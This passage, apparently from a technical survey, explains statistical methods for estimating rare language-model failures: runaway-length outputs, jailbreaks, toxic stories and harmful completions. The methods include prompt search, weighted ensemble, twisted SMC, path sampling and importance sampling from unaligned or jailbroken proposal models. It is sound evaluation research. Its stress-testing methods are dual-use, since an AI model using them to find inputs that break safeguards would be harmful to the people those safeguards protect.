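RARETRAP represents prompts continuously by generating each one from 200 Gaussian random numbers. A fixed random formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a "surrogate" language model, where each token has its own position. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. Small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts, and the Gaussian distribution gives every possible prompt a definite probability.

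The team studied two failures that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost entirely. RARETRAP starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that do worst, and generates 900 new ones at each further level. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the failure, it reports the direct estimate and stops.

One of the targets was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. A tenth of the first prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts at the last level led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10^-4. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with that many prompts would have found about one failure.

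In tests of 10 models with downloadable weights, the method reached the failure in all 40 combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour. In 16 of these, the first 200 prompts were enough to reach it. The table gives the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response for some of the models.

| Model | Model as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
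| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 | 0.385 |
| NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | not tested | 0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | not tested | 0.0003 |

Changing the surrogate changed the estimate for the same Nemotron model by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how common these failures are in deployment. Each surrogate defines a different artificial distribution of prompts, none of which represents what people send. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

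Even those comparisons need care, because a company's safeguards are part of the system under test. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share fell to about 30% by the fourth level, because blocked prompts do not produce long responses. In nearly all the GPT-5.4 responses that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the entire allowance, so the user would have received no text.

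Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities, where they have no such comparison. Tied scores can also cause errors, since different prompts can produce responses of the same length. If ties allow 250 of 1,000 samples to reach a level but the algorithm still multiplies by 0.1, the estimate becomes 2.5 times too low.

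### Learned scores

Response length is an easy score to use, because a 5,000-token response is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 50-token one is. There is no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns the score from examples. It converts each input into a neural network's internal representation and measures how close this is to the representations of known failures.

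On handwritten digits, the average error with the learned score was 400 to 500 times smaller than with ordinary subset simulation. The best score for digits did worse on jailbreaks, which were represented using Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies harmful text. A different score gave estimates within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error may be considerably larger.

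Some high-scoring inputs aren't jailbreaks and some jailbreaks don't score highly, so SCARCE applies a correction. It multiplies the probability of a high score by the share of high-scoring inputs that are real jailbreaks, then divides by the share of real jailbreaks that score highly. If these shares are 80% and 50%, the correction factor is 1.6. Measuring them requires labelled examples from the distribution in question, which may be impossible to get for a failure that nobody has seen.

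Wang and colleagues also prove that if the estimate at each level is not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true value. This result does not limit underestimates, so even an algorithm that always returned zero would satisfy it. Underestimates are the more dangerous error when judging whether a system is safe.

### Failures with a common feature

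Splitting is unnecessary if a modest number of ordinary tests reveals what the failures have in common. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in arithmetic word problems whose names and numbers can be changed. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

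The team used the cross-entropy method. They tested some problems, found which values occurred in the failures, and sampled those values more often in the next round. They used importance weights to correct the estimate for this uneven sampling. For the same precision, this method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than sampling problems uniformly.

The failure rates that the team measured were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, higher than the 0.001% (10^-5) that "five nines" reliability means. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The method learns only from failures it has already found, and the team left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. Intermediate levels would be most useful in those cases.

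### Estimation without samples

An alternative approach calculates a network's failure probability from its weights, without running the network or searching for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a network takes two independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds 3 times the first to 4 times the second. The output is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. If an output above 25 counts as a failure, the network fails when its output is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 2.9 × 10^-7.

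Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, after which the values are no longer Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 algorithm by Wilson Wu and colleagues that passes approximate values of the mean, variance and higher cumulants from layer to layer. The higher cumulants are numbers that describe how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. For wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, the algorithm can be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, including for some rare events.

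The approach could in principle estimate the probability of failures that no search can find, such as those in the hash example. But its guarantees and experiments so far cover only untrained networks. Training creates dependencies among the weights that random networks lack, and ordinary prompts do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

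## Splitting a model's output while it is being generated

A model that draws its tokens at random can fail on a prompt it usually handles well. Because this rare event happens while the model is writing, an analyst can apply splitting to the response instead of the input. Language models suit this approach because software can save a half-written response, copy it, and have the model continue each copy with new random numbers. The copies soon differ, so the analyst needs no MCMC steps to vary them. The analyst also doesn't need a reverse process or have to compute the probability of a response.

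### Weighted ensemble

Huber and Kim introduced the weighted ensemble method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. The algorithm keeps N partly written responses, called prefixes, to one fixed prompt. Each starts empty with a weight of 1/N.

1. The model extends every prefix to the next checkpoint, a chosen number of tokens later. The weights stay the same.
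2. The algorithm sorts the prefixes into bins, ideally so that those in the same bin are about equally likely to end in failure.
3. It divides N places among the bins that contain at least one prefix. Liu and colleagues give each of these bins roughly the same number.
4. It fills each bin's places with copies of that bin's prefixes, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. If a bin has n places, each copy gets 1/n of the bin's total weight.
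5. It repeats these steps until the responses are complete, skipping steps 2 to 4 at the end. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

Suppose four prefixes, A to D, each have weight 1/4. A, B and C look harmless and share a bin, while D looks suspicious and has its own. The method draws two copies from each bin and splits the bin's total weight equally between them. The two copies drawn from A, B and C each get 3/8, and the two copies of D each get 1/8. The total weight is still 1, but half of the computation now goes into continuing D, up from a quarter.

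Counting failures in four runs can only give an estimate that is a multiple of 1/4. Repeated splitting produces failures with smaller and smaller weights, so even four prefixes can give a nonzero estimate far below 1/4.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, suppose A, B, C and D would end in failure with probabilities 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by the prefix's weight and adding the results gives 0.02575, the failure probability that the four prefixes represent. After resampling, the copies of D still contribute 0.025. The other two copies contribute between 0 and 0.0015, depending on the draw, and 0.00075 on average, so the average total is still 0.02575.

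At the start, when every prefix is empty, the represented failure probability is p. Extending the prefixes doesn't change its average, because a prefix's failure probability is the average of its continuations' failure probabilities. Resampling doesn't change the average either, as the example shows. Once the responses are complete, each one has either failed or not, so the represented failure probability is the total weight of the failures, which is the estimate. The estimate's average is therefore p.

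This argument holds for any choice of bins, as long as the choice depends only on what has happened so far and every occupied bin gets at least one place. A bin without a place would lose its weight, along with any failures its prefixes would have led to.

### The ideal score

The bins affect how much the estimate varies between runs, because resampling adds variance only when prefixes in the same bin have different failure probabilities. In the example, the bin with A, B and C adds variance, but D's bin does not. The ideal score for sorting prefixes is therefore the probability that a prefix will end in failure, which Liu and colleagues call the prefix value function.

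Calculating this score exactly is as hard as the original problem, because it means averaging over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences for the next ten tokens alone. Estimating the score by sampling continuations also takes too much compute. If a prefix leads to failure with probability 10^-4, measuring that probability to within 10% takes about a million continuations, and the algorithm has thousands of prefixes to score at every checkpoint.

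The bins only have to group prefixes with similar failure probabilities, so a rough substitute can work. One option is the judge's score on the unfinished text, but this measures how harmful the text already is, and a story that will turn toxic can have a harmless opening. Liu and colleagues therefore cluster prefixes by the model's hidden representations (its internal activations) at early checkpoints, then switch to bins based on the judge's score. Outsiders without access to these representations could use the score throughout, or representations from another model.

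Poor bins can make the method worse than counting. Suppose the algorithm puts a random 1% of the prefixes in a separate bin and gives that bin half the places. Half the computation then goes to prefixes that are no more likely to fail than the others. According to Liu and colleagues' variance formula, this nearly doubles the checkpoint's contribution to the variance.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

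Another approach is to train a network to approximate the ideal score. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues did this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), two years before the weighted ensemble experiments. Their network assigns each prefix a twist, a positive number that should be higher for prefixes more likely to end in failure.

In the simplest version, the algorithm weights each prefix after every new token by its new twist divided by its old one. It then resamples the prefixes in proportion to these weights. At the last token, the algorithm replaces the new twist with 1 if the response failed and 0 if it did not. The estimate is the product of the average weights from all the steps.

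Suppose a three-token response starts with a twist of 1, has twists of 0.01 and 0.2 after its first two tokens, and ends in failure. Its weights are 0.01, 20 and 5, which multiply to 1. Any other positive twists would also cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even when the twists are bad. The average weight at each step estimates the ratio of two successive normalising constants, so the steps form another chain of free-energy differences.

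Zhao and colleagues also use the twists to sample promising tokens more often, and correct the weights to account for this. With ideal twists, every run would then return exactly p. Unlike weighted ensemble, this version needs the model's token probabilities.

The network is hard to train because it learns from examples of failure. At p = 10^-5, collecting 100 failures by direct sampling takes about ten million runs, which are already enough to estimate p to within 10%. A partly trained network can help find more examples, but only once it produces some failures. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* reports that learning becomes difficult when the desired outputs are unlikely under the original model. It addresses this by retraining the model in rounds, so that those outputs gradually become more common.

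*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. The 21 tasks each paired a prompt with an unwanted behaviour, such as swearing, and the behaviours' probabilities ranged from 10^-5 to 10^-1. The team drew 50 million responses to each prompt, so it had hundreds of real examples of even the rarest behaviours. The benchmark measures how closely a trained model's failures resemble the original model's, which affects how well the trained model would work as a proposal distribution. Twist learning did no better than fine-tuning the model on failures found by direct sampling. The training methods often failed on the rarest tasks, where they found few examples to learn from.

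In some physical systems, we can learn the ideal score by starting from failures and watching the system recover. For example, the printer from the first section is idle a quarter of the time and obeys detailed balance. If idle counts as failure, the printer is always busy one minute after a failure, which is 4/3 times its usual rate of three quarters. Multiplying 4/3 by the overall failure probability of 1/4 gives 1/3, the probability that a busy printer will be idle a minute later.

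*Foresight* (2026) trains a classifier to tell recovering states from ordinary ones and uses its output as the twist. Any positive twist gives an unbiased estimate, even if the classifier is miscalibrated, whereas calculating the failure probability directly from a miscalibrated classifier would give a biased one. The approach does not apply to text generation, because a harmful response never relaxes back into an ordinary one.

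A more promising approach for text is to train the twists in levels, like the levels used for rare inputs. Four of the five researchers behind the weighted ensemble experiments introduced such a method in 2026, called Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC. Xun and colleagues describe training the twists on responses with progressively higher classifier scores. Responses with intermediate scores are common enough to train on before any failures have been found.

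This method requires a graded score, so Xun and colleagues left it out of their benchmark, which only labels a response as showing the behaviour or not. They argue that most behaviours of interest have no intermediate signal, since an agent, for example, either tries to hack a website or does not. Weighted ensemble also has trouble if its bins depend only on a yes-or-no judge, because every prefix that has not yet failed falls in the same bin and resampling within that bin just adds noise. Bins based on the model's hidden representations might still separate the prefixes.

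### Toxic stories

Toxicity does have a graded score. Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensemble on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, using a toxicity classifier to score the output. In one prompt, a girl finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it. Direct sampling from that prompt produced about 13 toxic continuations in 1,048,576 attempts, a failure probability of 1.24 × 10^-5.

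The team then made repeated runs of 14,336 samples each. It reports 40 runs, although the percentages of zero estimates for weighted ensemble fit 34 better. Efficiency in the table is the variance of direct sampling divided by the method's variance, for the same number of samples. The last row is calculated from the reference probability.

| Bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with a zero estimate | Efficiency |
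|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, layer 4, all tokens | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.00 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Hybrid, layer 3 and final layer, last token | 1.25 × 10^-5 | 2.07 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Hybrid, layer 3, last token | 1.19 × 10^-5 | 2.93 × 10^-5 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10^-5 | 4.79 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10^-5 | 7.00 × 10^-5 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| None (direct sampling) | 1.24 × 10^-5 | 2.94 × 10^-5 | 84% | 1 |

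With score-only bins, 97.3% of the final stories were toxic, yet the estimate was less precise than counting. The effective sample size was almost the same for the score-only bins (751) and the best hybrid (752), although the efficiencies of the two methods differed by a factor of nearly six. The usual formula for effective sample size uses only the final weights, so it does not account for many stories descending from the same few prefixes.

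Even for the best hybrid, the standard deviation was larger than the estimate. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling. This reduction is small compared with those in the theoretical examples in earlier sections. The true reduction may be even smaller, because Liu and colleagues picked these hybrids from a larger set they had tried.

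The close agreement between the best hybrid's average over 40 runs and the reference probability is partly luck. The average still has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference probability has one of about 28% because it is based on only 13 failures.

Liu and colleagues also tested twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steering-based estimator of Angell and colleagues. The standard deviations were 4.31 × 10^-5 and 3.72 × 10^-5, which correspond to efficiencies of roughly 0.5 and 0.6, so neither method beat counting on this prompt.

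To find out which checkpoints cause the most variance, Liu and colleagues look at how much of each prefix's weight ends up in failures. This diagnostic was zero for the random bins, because a run that finds no failures gives every prefix an estimated failure probability of zero and so makes them all seem equally safe. The diagnostic alone would therefore rank the random bins as the best, even though they were the worst.

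### Harmful requests to a larger model

The team also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a safety-trained model, on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They ran each method five times with 1,024 samples per run, and used 10,000 direct samples to get the reference probabilities. The table shows how far the average of each method's five runs was from the reference. The last column shows the typical error of direct sampling with the same total of 5,120 responses.

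| Topic | Reference probability | Hybrid bins | Score-only bins | Twisted SMC | Steering-based estimator | Direct sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 14% | 32% | 54% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 16% | 46% | 79% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 61% | 100% | 129% | 28% |

The hybrid bins had the smallest error of the four methods on every topic, and weighted ensemble took less time than the methods that need training. However, these failures are common enough to estimate by direct sampling, which would typically have been more accurate on the first two topics and about as accurate on the third. On hate and harassment, only 2.33% of the hybrid's final responses were failures, a smaller share than in the model's ordinary output. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no failures on illegal goods, so its error there was 100%.

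These results show that weighted ensemble can run on a modern model, but they don't test it on the rare failures it is meant for. The toxic stories are rare failures, but they come from a model with only 33 million parameters.

### Changing the definition of failure

A developer may decide after a test that the definition of failure was too narrow. The developer can then reuse the old weighted ensemble samples to estimate the probability of failure under a new definition, because the original model generated all of them and their weights do not depend on the definition. Liu and colleagues prove that the new estimate is also unbiased.

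They tested this on a story about a rhinoceros by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after the runs had finished, which raised the reference probability from 4.39 × 10^-5 to 2.89 × 10^-4. Rescoring the old samples gave 2.85 × 10^-4 with the hybrid bins that had done best on the cabinet story and 3.30 × 10^-4 with the score-only bins. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.13 × 10^-4 and the steering-based estimator gave 1.21 × 10^-4, both around 60% too low.

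Both methods had learned to write stories that score above 5, so they produced too few with scores between 3 and 5. A perfect proposal for the original definition would have done even worse, because it would never have produced the new failures. Its estimate would have stayed at 4.39 × 10^-5, about 85% too low.

The new failures in this test were milder versions of the old ones, and weighted ensemble passes through mildly toxic text on its way to very toxic text. If the new definition of failure added something unrelated to toxicity, such as leaking a password, the old samples would still give an unbiased estimate. But the bins would not have directed extra computation towards leaked passwords, so the estimate would probably be no more precise than one from counting.

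## Transition path sampling of whole outputs

Transition path sampling starts with a finished response and repeatedly rewrites part of it, whereas splitting works on unfinished responses. Dorman and colleagues used transition path sampling to estimate the probabilities of rare responses.

Chemists use the method to study events such as protein folding. An unfolded protein can wriggle for a long time before it suddenly folds, so an ordinary simulation spends almost all its time waiting. Transition path sampling simulates only the folding. It starts from one path, a sequence of molecular states that leads from the unfolded shape to the folded one, and then repeats a "shooting move", which *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) describes as follows:

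1. Pick a random moment on the path and slightly change the molecule's state at that moment.
2. Simulate forwards and backwards in time from the changed state to get a new path.
3. If the new path still joins the two shapes, accept it with a probability that depends on how probable the path is. Otherwise, keep the old path and count it again.

A small change usually produces another folding path, but one very similar to the last. According to *Precision shooting* (2008), the best compromise is often a change that the algorithm accepts about 40% of the time.

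The result is a collection of folding paths, which shows how the protein folds but not how often. Finding the rate takes a second stage, umbrella sampling. This stage collects paths that end in each of a series of windows between the two shapes, then joins the results. The version for text also has two stages.

### Rewriting the end of a text

For text, the algorithm cuts the response at a random token, keeps everything before the cut, and has the model write a new ending. The most similar method in physics is one-way shooting. *Practical guide to replica exchange transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling* (2022) explains that this method replaces only part of the path.

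Dorman and colleagues do not require every response to be a failure. They sample a tilted distribution instead:

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)/Z(λ)

Here p(x) is the model's probability of the response x, φ(x) is its score, and λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. A negative λ makes high scores more common.

To derive the acceptance rule, suppose the old response x and the new response x′ share a beginning a, and then end in b and b′. The model gives x the probability p(a)p(b|a), and it proposes the new ending with probability p(b′|a). Let A(x→x′) be the probability of accepting the change. Detailed balance requires

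e^(−λφ(x)) p(a) p(b|a) × p(b′|a) × A(x→x′) = e^(−λφ(x′)) p(a) p(b′|a) × p(b|a) × A(x′→x)

The normalising constant Z(λ) has already cancelled. The three probabilities from the model appear on both sides, so they cancel too. The Metropolis-Hastings choice that satisfies what remains is

A(x→x′) = min(1, e^(−λ(φ(x′)−φ(x))))

This rule assumes that both responses have the same length. If they don't, the exponential must be multiplied by the old length divided by the new one, because a random cut is less likely to fall at any particular place in a longer text. Detailed balance here is a property of the sampler, not of the model.

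Suppose a model finishes "the dog" with "sat" 90% of the time and "bit" 10% of the time, and the scores are 0 for "sat" and 1 for "bit". With λ = −ln 9, "bit" gets nine times its usual weight, so the two endings should be equally common. From "sat", the model proposes "bit" with probability 0.1 and the sampler always accepts. From "bit", the model proposes "sat" with probability 0.9 and the sampler accepts one time in nine, so the probability of switching is also 0.1. The chain therefore spends half its time on each ending.

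### Combining several tilts

An analyst who saw only this chain would know that half its responses contain "bit", but would need Z(λ) to work out how often the original model writes it. Dorman and colleagues run chains at several tilts, add some ordinary samples (λ = 0), and treat the whole pool as one large sample from a mixture of distributions. If the pool has Nₖ samples from tilt λₖ, whose normalising constant is Zₖ, each response in it gets the weight

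w(x) = 1/Σₖ (Nₖ e^(−λₖφ(x))/Zₖ)

This is an ordinary importance weight divided by the number of samples, and the model's own probabilities cancel again. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failures in the pool.

The weights depend on the unknown constants. But each constant is the average of e^(−λφ) over the original model's responses, so the same weights can estimate it:

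Zⱼ = Σₓ w(x) e^(−λⱼφ(x))

The sum runs over every response in the pool. Each constant depends on all the others, so a computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the values stop changing. This method is called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). It extends the two-distribution method from the RNA experiments to any number of distributions.

In the dog example, suppose the pool has 100 ordinary samples (90 "sat", 10 "bit") and 100 tilted ones (50 of each). Z is 1 for the ordinary samples. If we start by guessing that Z is also 1 for the tilted samples, successive rounds give 1.24, 1.43 and 1.56, and the value eventually settles at 1.8. Each "bit" then has a weight of 1/(100 + 900/1.8) = 1/600. The pool contains 60 of them, so the estimated probability of "bit" is 60/600 = 0.1, which is correct.

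MBAR works only if neighbouring distributions overlap, since otherwise the pooled samples cannot determine the ratio of their normalising constants. Its weights are optimal for independent samples, but successive states of a Markov chain are correlated. Unlike the weighted ensemble estimate, the MBAR estimate is not exactly unbiased, though it approaches the true value as the chains get longer. Dorman and colleagues raise the tilt in stages along each chain, as in annealed importance sampling, but they do not use the work to correct for a chain that lags behind its target distribution.

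If the definition of failure widens, samples already drawn with this method could still give a valid estimate, though perhaps an imprecise one, because a tilted distribution gives every possible response some probability. Liu and colleagues, however, list the method among those whose samples may become useless after such a change.

### Hard-to-read children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the story-writing model used in the weighted ensemble experiments. Most of their results come from completions of exactly 100 tokens to a single prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros.

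They used two scores. One was the log probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the level of education a reader needs:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A text with four characters per word and ten words per sentence scores 2.4 on the readability index, while one with 5.5 characters per word and 20 words per sentence scores 14.5, about university level. A model trained on stories for small children should rarely write the second kind, so a high score stands in for unwanted behaviour. The team capped the index at 15, partly because a few extreme texts made the chains reject almost every change.

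For each score, direct sampling used 4.2 million completions, or about 420 million tokens. Transition path sampling used ten strengths of tilt in each direction, with 40,000 steps per chain at each strength. This produced about 8 million completions, but each step cuts the text at a random point and keeps half of it on average, so the method generated about 400 million new tokens. The team added 200,000 ordinary samples.

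They discarded the first 10% of each chain's steps, then checked convergence with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one and is close to 1 when the chains agree. If it reached 1.1 at some tilt, they discarded all the samples from that tilt. About 7 million completions remained in the readability analysis. To get 96% confidence intervals, they resampled whole chains at random 100 times and repeated the calculation each time, including the convergence check.

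The resulting histograms extended to probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. The intervals in the tails were also much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling. The method also reached further than direct sampling in nearly all the tails for four other prompts.

However, the most extreme estimates had not settled. Some tail bins differed between the first half of the chains and the full chains by nearly as much as their final height. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which is reasonable if the first halves gave about twice the final value. But the first halves could instead have given almost zero, in which case the estimates may still have been rising. The changes were often about as large as the half-width of the confidence interval, so the intervals left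 out a substantial source of error. Running more chains of the same length would not remove this error, so the team recommends longer chains.

Direct sampling found few or no completions in these bins, so it could not show whether the estimates were right.

### A test with known answers

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small. At every position, the model computes a probability for the target token, even if it then draws a different one. The event's probability is exactly the average, over ordinary outputs, of the sum of these probabilities through the target's first appearance. About a million outputs are enough to estimate even very small probabilities this way.

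The chains used the target's average log probability across the ten positions as their score. Yang and colleagues ran ten chains through ten tilts, with 1,219 steps per chain at each tilt, and added 6,090 ordinary samples, for a total of about 128,000 outputs.

| Target token | Reference probability | Share of sampled outputs with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 6.0 × 10^-4 |
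| atten | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 6.7 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 0 |

The method's estimate was accurate for the most common event and about 35% too low for the second most common. It never found the token for the other three. Yang and colleagues' own method, which samples from a modified copy of the model, found the token for all five.

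They blame the sampler's local moves, which change only the end of an output and so have trouble finding isolated groups of failures. The tilts were also weak. Suppose the target has a probability of 10^-9 at every position, and a new beginning makes it certain at one of them. The average log probability rises by ln(10^9)/10, about 2.1, so the strongest tilt in the test multiplies the output's weight by only e^2.1, about 8. In the test, "atten" was about six times as common as in ordinary outputs. With the same increase, 128,000 outputs would contain "iminary" 1.4 times on average and "sembly" 0.09 times, so the zeros are not surprising.

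Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every event without tuning them, and their chains at each tilt were about 33 times shorter than those in the story experiment. The test therefore shows that the method can fail badly with modest computation. It doesn't show how the method would do with longer chains and stronger tilts, though stronger tilts cause a different problem.

### How chains get stuck

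Dorman and colleagues found that strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive text. One story introduced a character called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The model gives such text a fairly high probability once the repetition has started, and the long "words" give the text an extreme readability score.

Suppose the tilt multiplies a text's weight by e for every point of the score, and a chain has reached a text ten points above normal. A cut near the beginning discards nearly everything that made the score high, so the new text will usually have a normal score. The sampler accepts such a text with probability e^-10, or about one in 22,000. Only about 5% of cuts in a 100-token text come early enough to change the fifth token, so replacing that token could take around 440,000 steps, during which the chain keeps rewriting the last part of the same text.

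If the model has another way to produce a high score, such as one endless sentence, the chain is unlikely to reach it because every route between the two kinds of text passes through texts with ordinary scores.

A failure can also be isolated from ordinary text. With a yes-or-no score, all safe responses score the same, so the tilt doesn't steer the chain toward failures, and it reaches one only by chance. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend a graded score instead, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe content. This helps only if responses with more of those words are closer to failure.

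The Gelman–Rubin statistic cannot detect a failure that every chain has missed, because the chains will agree. If one chain in ten finds a new group of failures and stays there, the chains disagree, and the 1.1 rule removes all the samples from that tilt, including those that contain the new failures.

Other text samplers get stuck too. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studied chains that use a model trained to fill in missing words. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, a passage about rabies kept much of its original meaning for thousands of steps.

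### Possible remedies

Dorman and colleagues suggest several improvements but did not test them. One is replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, which runs chains at different tilts side by side and sometimes swaps their texts. The sampler accepts a swap between chains i and j with probability

min(1, e^((λᵢ−λⱼ)(φ(xᵢ)−φ(xⱼ))))

If the chain with λ = −1 has a text scoring 14 and the chain with λ = −0.8 has one scoring 10, the probability of swapping them is e^-0.8, or 45%. Through swaps, a text stuck at a strong tilt can move to weaker tilts, where the sampler accepts larger changes, and a different text can take its place. Replica exchange can pass a text between chains only after one of them has found it. If the score does not help predict a failure, even the untilted chain finds it no faster than direct sampling would.

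Another option is to build the text up gradually. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) does this, using similar chains to draw better answers from a model. According to the paper, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially for long texts, so its algorithm samples a series of intermediate distributions and starts the chain for each one from the previous one's samples.

The sampler could also use moves other than shooting. *Enhanced path sampling using subtrajectory Monte Carlo moves* (Zhang, Riccardi and van Erp, 2022) reports moves that are more efficient than shooting in molecular simulation. For text, a model that can fill in a gap could rewrite the beginning or middle of a response while keeping the end, so an early change would no longer destroy a high-scoring ending.

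Larger changes are not always better. If the original model rewrites a whole response in search of a rare failure, each proposal is just another direct sample. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), chains that rewrote the whole output converged faster than chains that kept part of it, but the task there was to write text that fits a grammar, which software can enforce while the model writes.

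A different model could write the new endings: the same model with a jailbreak prompt, a smaller and cheaper one, or one fine-tuned to produce high scores. The probabilities then no longer cancel. If the new writer gives an ending the probability q, the exponential in the acceptance rule has to be multiplied by

[p(b′|a)/q(b′|a)] × [q(b|a)/p(b|a)]

Proposals from the fine-tuned model can include failures that the original model would almost never write. If the fine-tuned model matched the tilted distribution perfectly, it would produce independent samples from that distribution, and the Markov chain would be unnecessary.

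## Importance sampling from a modified model

If a modified model writes failures often enough, an analyst can draw whole responses from it and correct each one with an importance weight, without using a Markov chain. This requires an extra model, which Liu and colleagues avoid in their weighted ensemble method by sampling only from the original, but it can make failures far more common in the samples. In the token test from the previous section, Yang and colleagues' modified model raised the frequency of the rarest event from one in 70 million outputs to one in four.

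### The estimator and its ideal proposal

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes the response x, and let Q(x) be the probability that the modified model writes it. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x) over all failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

The last expression is an average over the modified model's responses, in which each failure contributes its weight P(x)/Q(x) and every other response contributes zero. To estimate it, the analyst draws N responses from the modified model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N.

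Because we divide by Q(x), the modified model must be able to write every failure the original can. It doesn't need to be able to write every harmless response, since those count as zero.

The ideal proposal has Q(x) = P(x)/p for every failure, which makes all the weights equal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* derives what a less perfect proposal costs. Suppose the modified model fails with probability r, and let c be the relative variance of the weights among its failures (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The squared relative error from N samples is

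(1 − r + c)/(rN)

Estimating the probability to within 10% takes 1,900 samples both when r = 0.5 and c = 9 and when r = 0.1 and c = 1. A modified model that fails five times as often as another can therefore be no better as a proposal if its failures are distributed less like the original model's.

The samples may not show that c is large. For example, suppose the original model fails in two ways, A with probability 10^-6 and B with probability 9 × 10^-6, and the modified model produces A half the time but B only once in a million responses. Then 1,000 samples from the modified model will probably contain about 500 A failures, each with weight 2 × 10^-6, and no B failures. The estimate is therefore about 10^-6, a tenth of the true value. Because all the observed failures have equal weight, their effective sample size equals their number, and the apparent standard error is only about 3% of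 the estimate.

About one experiment in a thousand contains a failure of type B. That failure has a weight of 9, which makes the estimate 0.009, or 900 times the true value.

### How weights degrade with length

Software computes a weight one token at a time, dividing the original model's probability for each token by the modified model's and multiplying the ratios together. If the original model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5, and the modified model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the ratios are 2, 0.05 and 1, and the weight is 0.1.

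The log weight is a sum with one term per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. If each token adds an independent term with variance v, the log weight of a T-token response has variance Tv and is roughly Gaussian when T is large. The relative variance of the weight is then e^(Tv) − 1, the same formula as for Gaussian work. The table uses v = 0.01, so the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The last column assumes that every sampled response is a failure.

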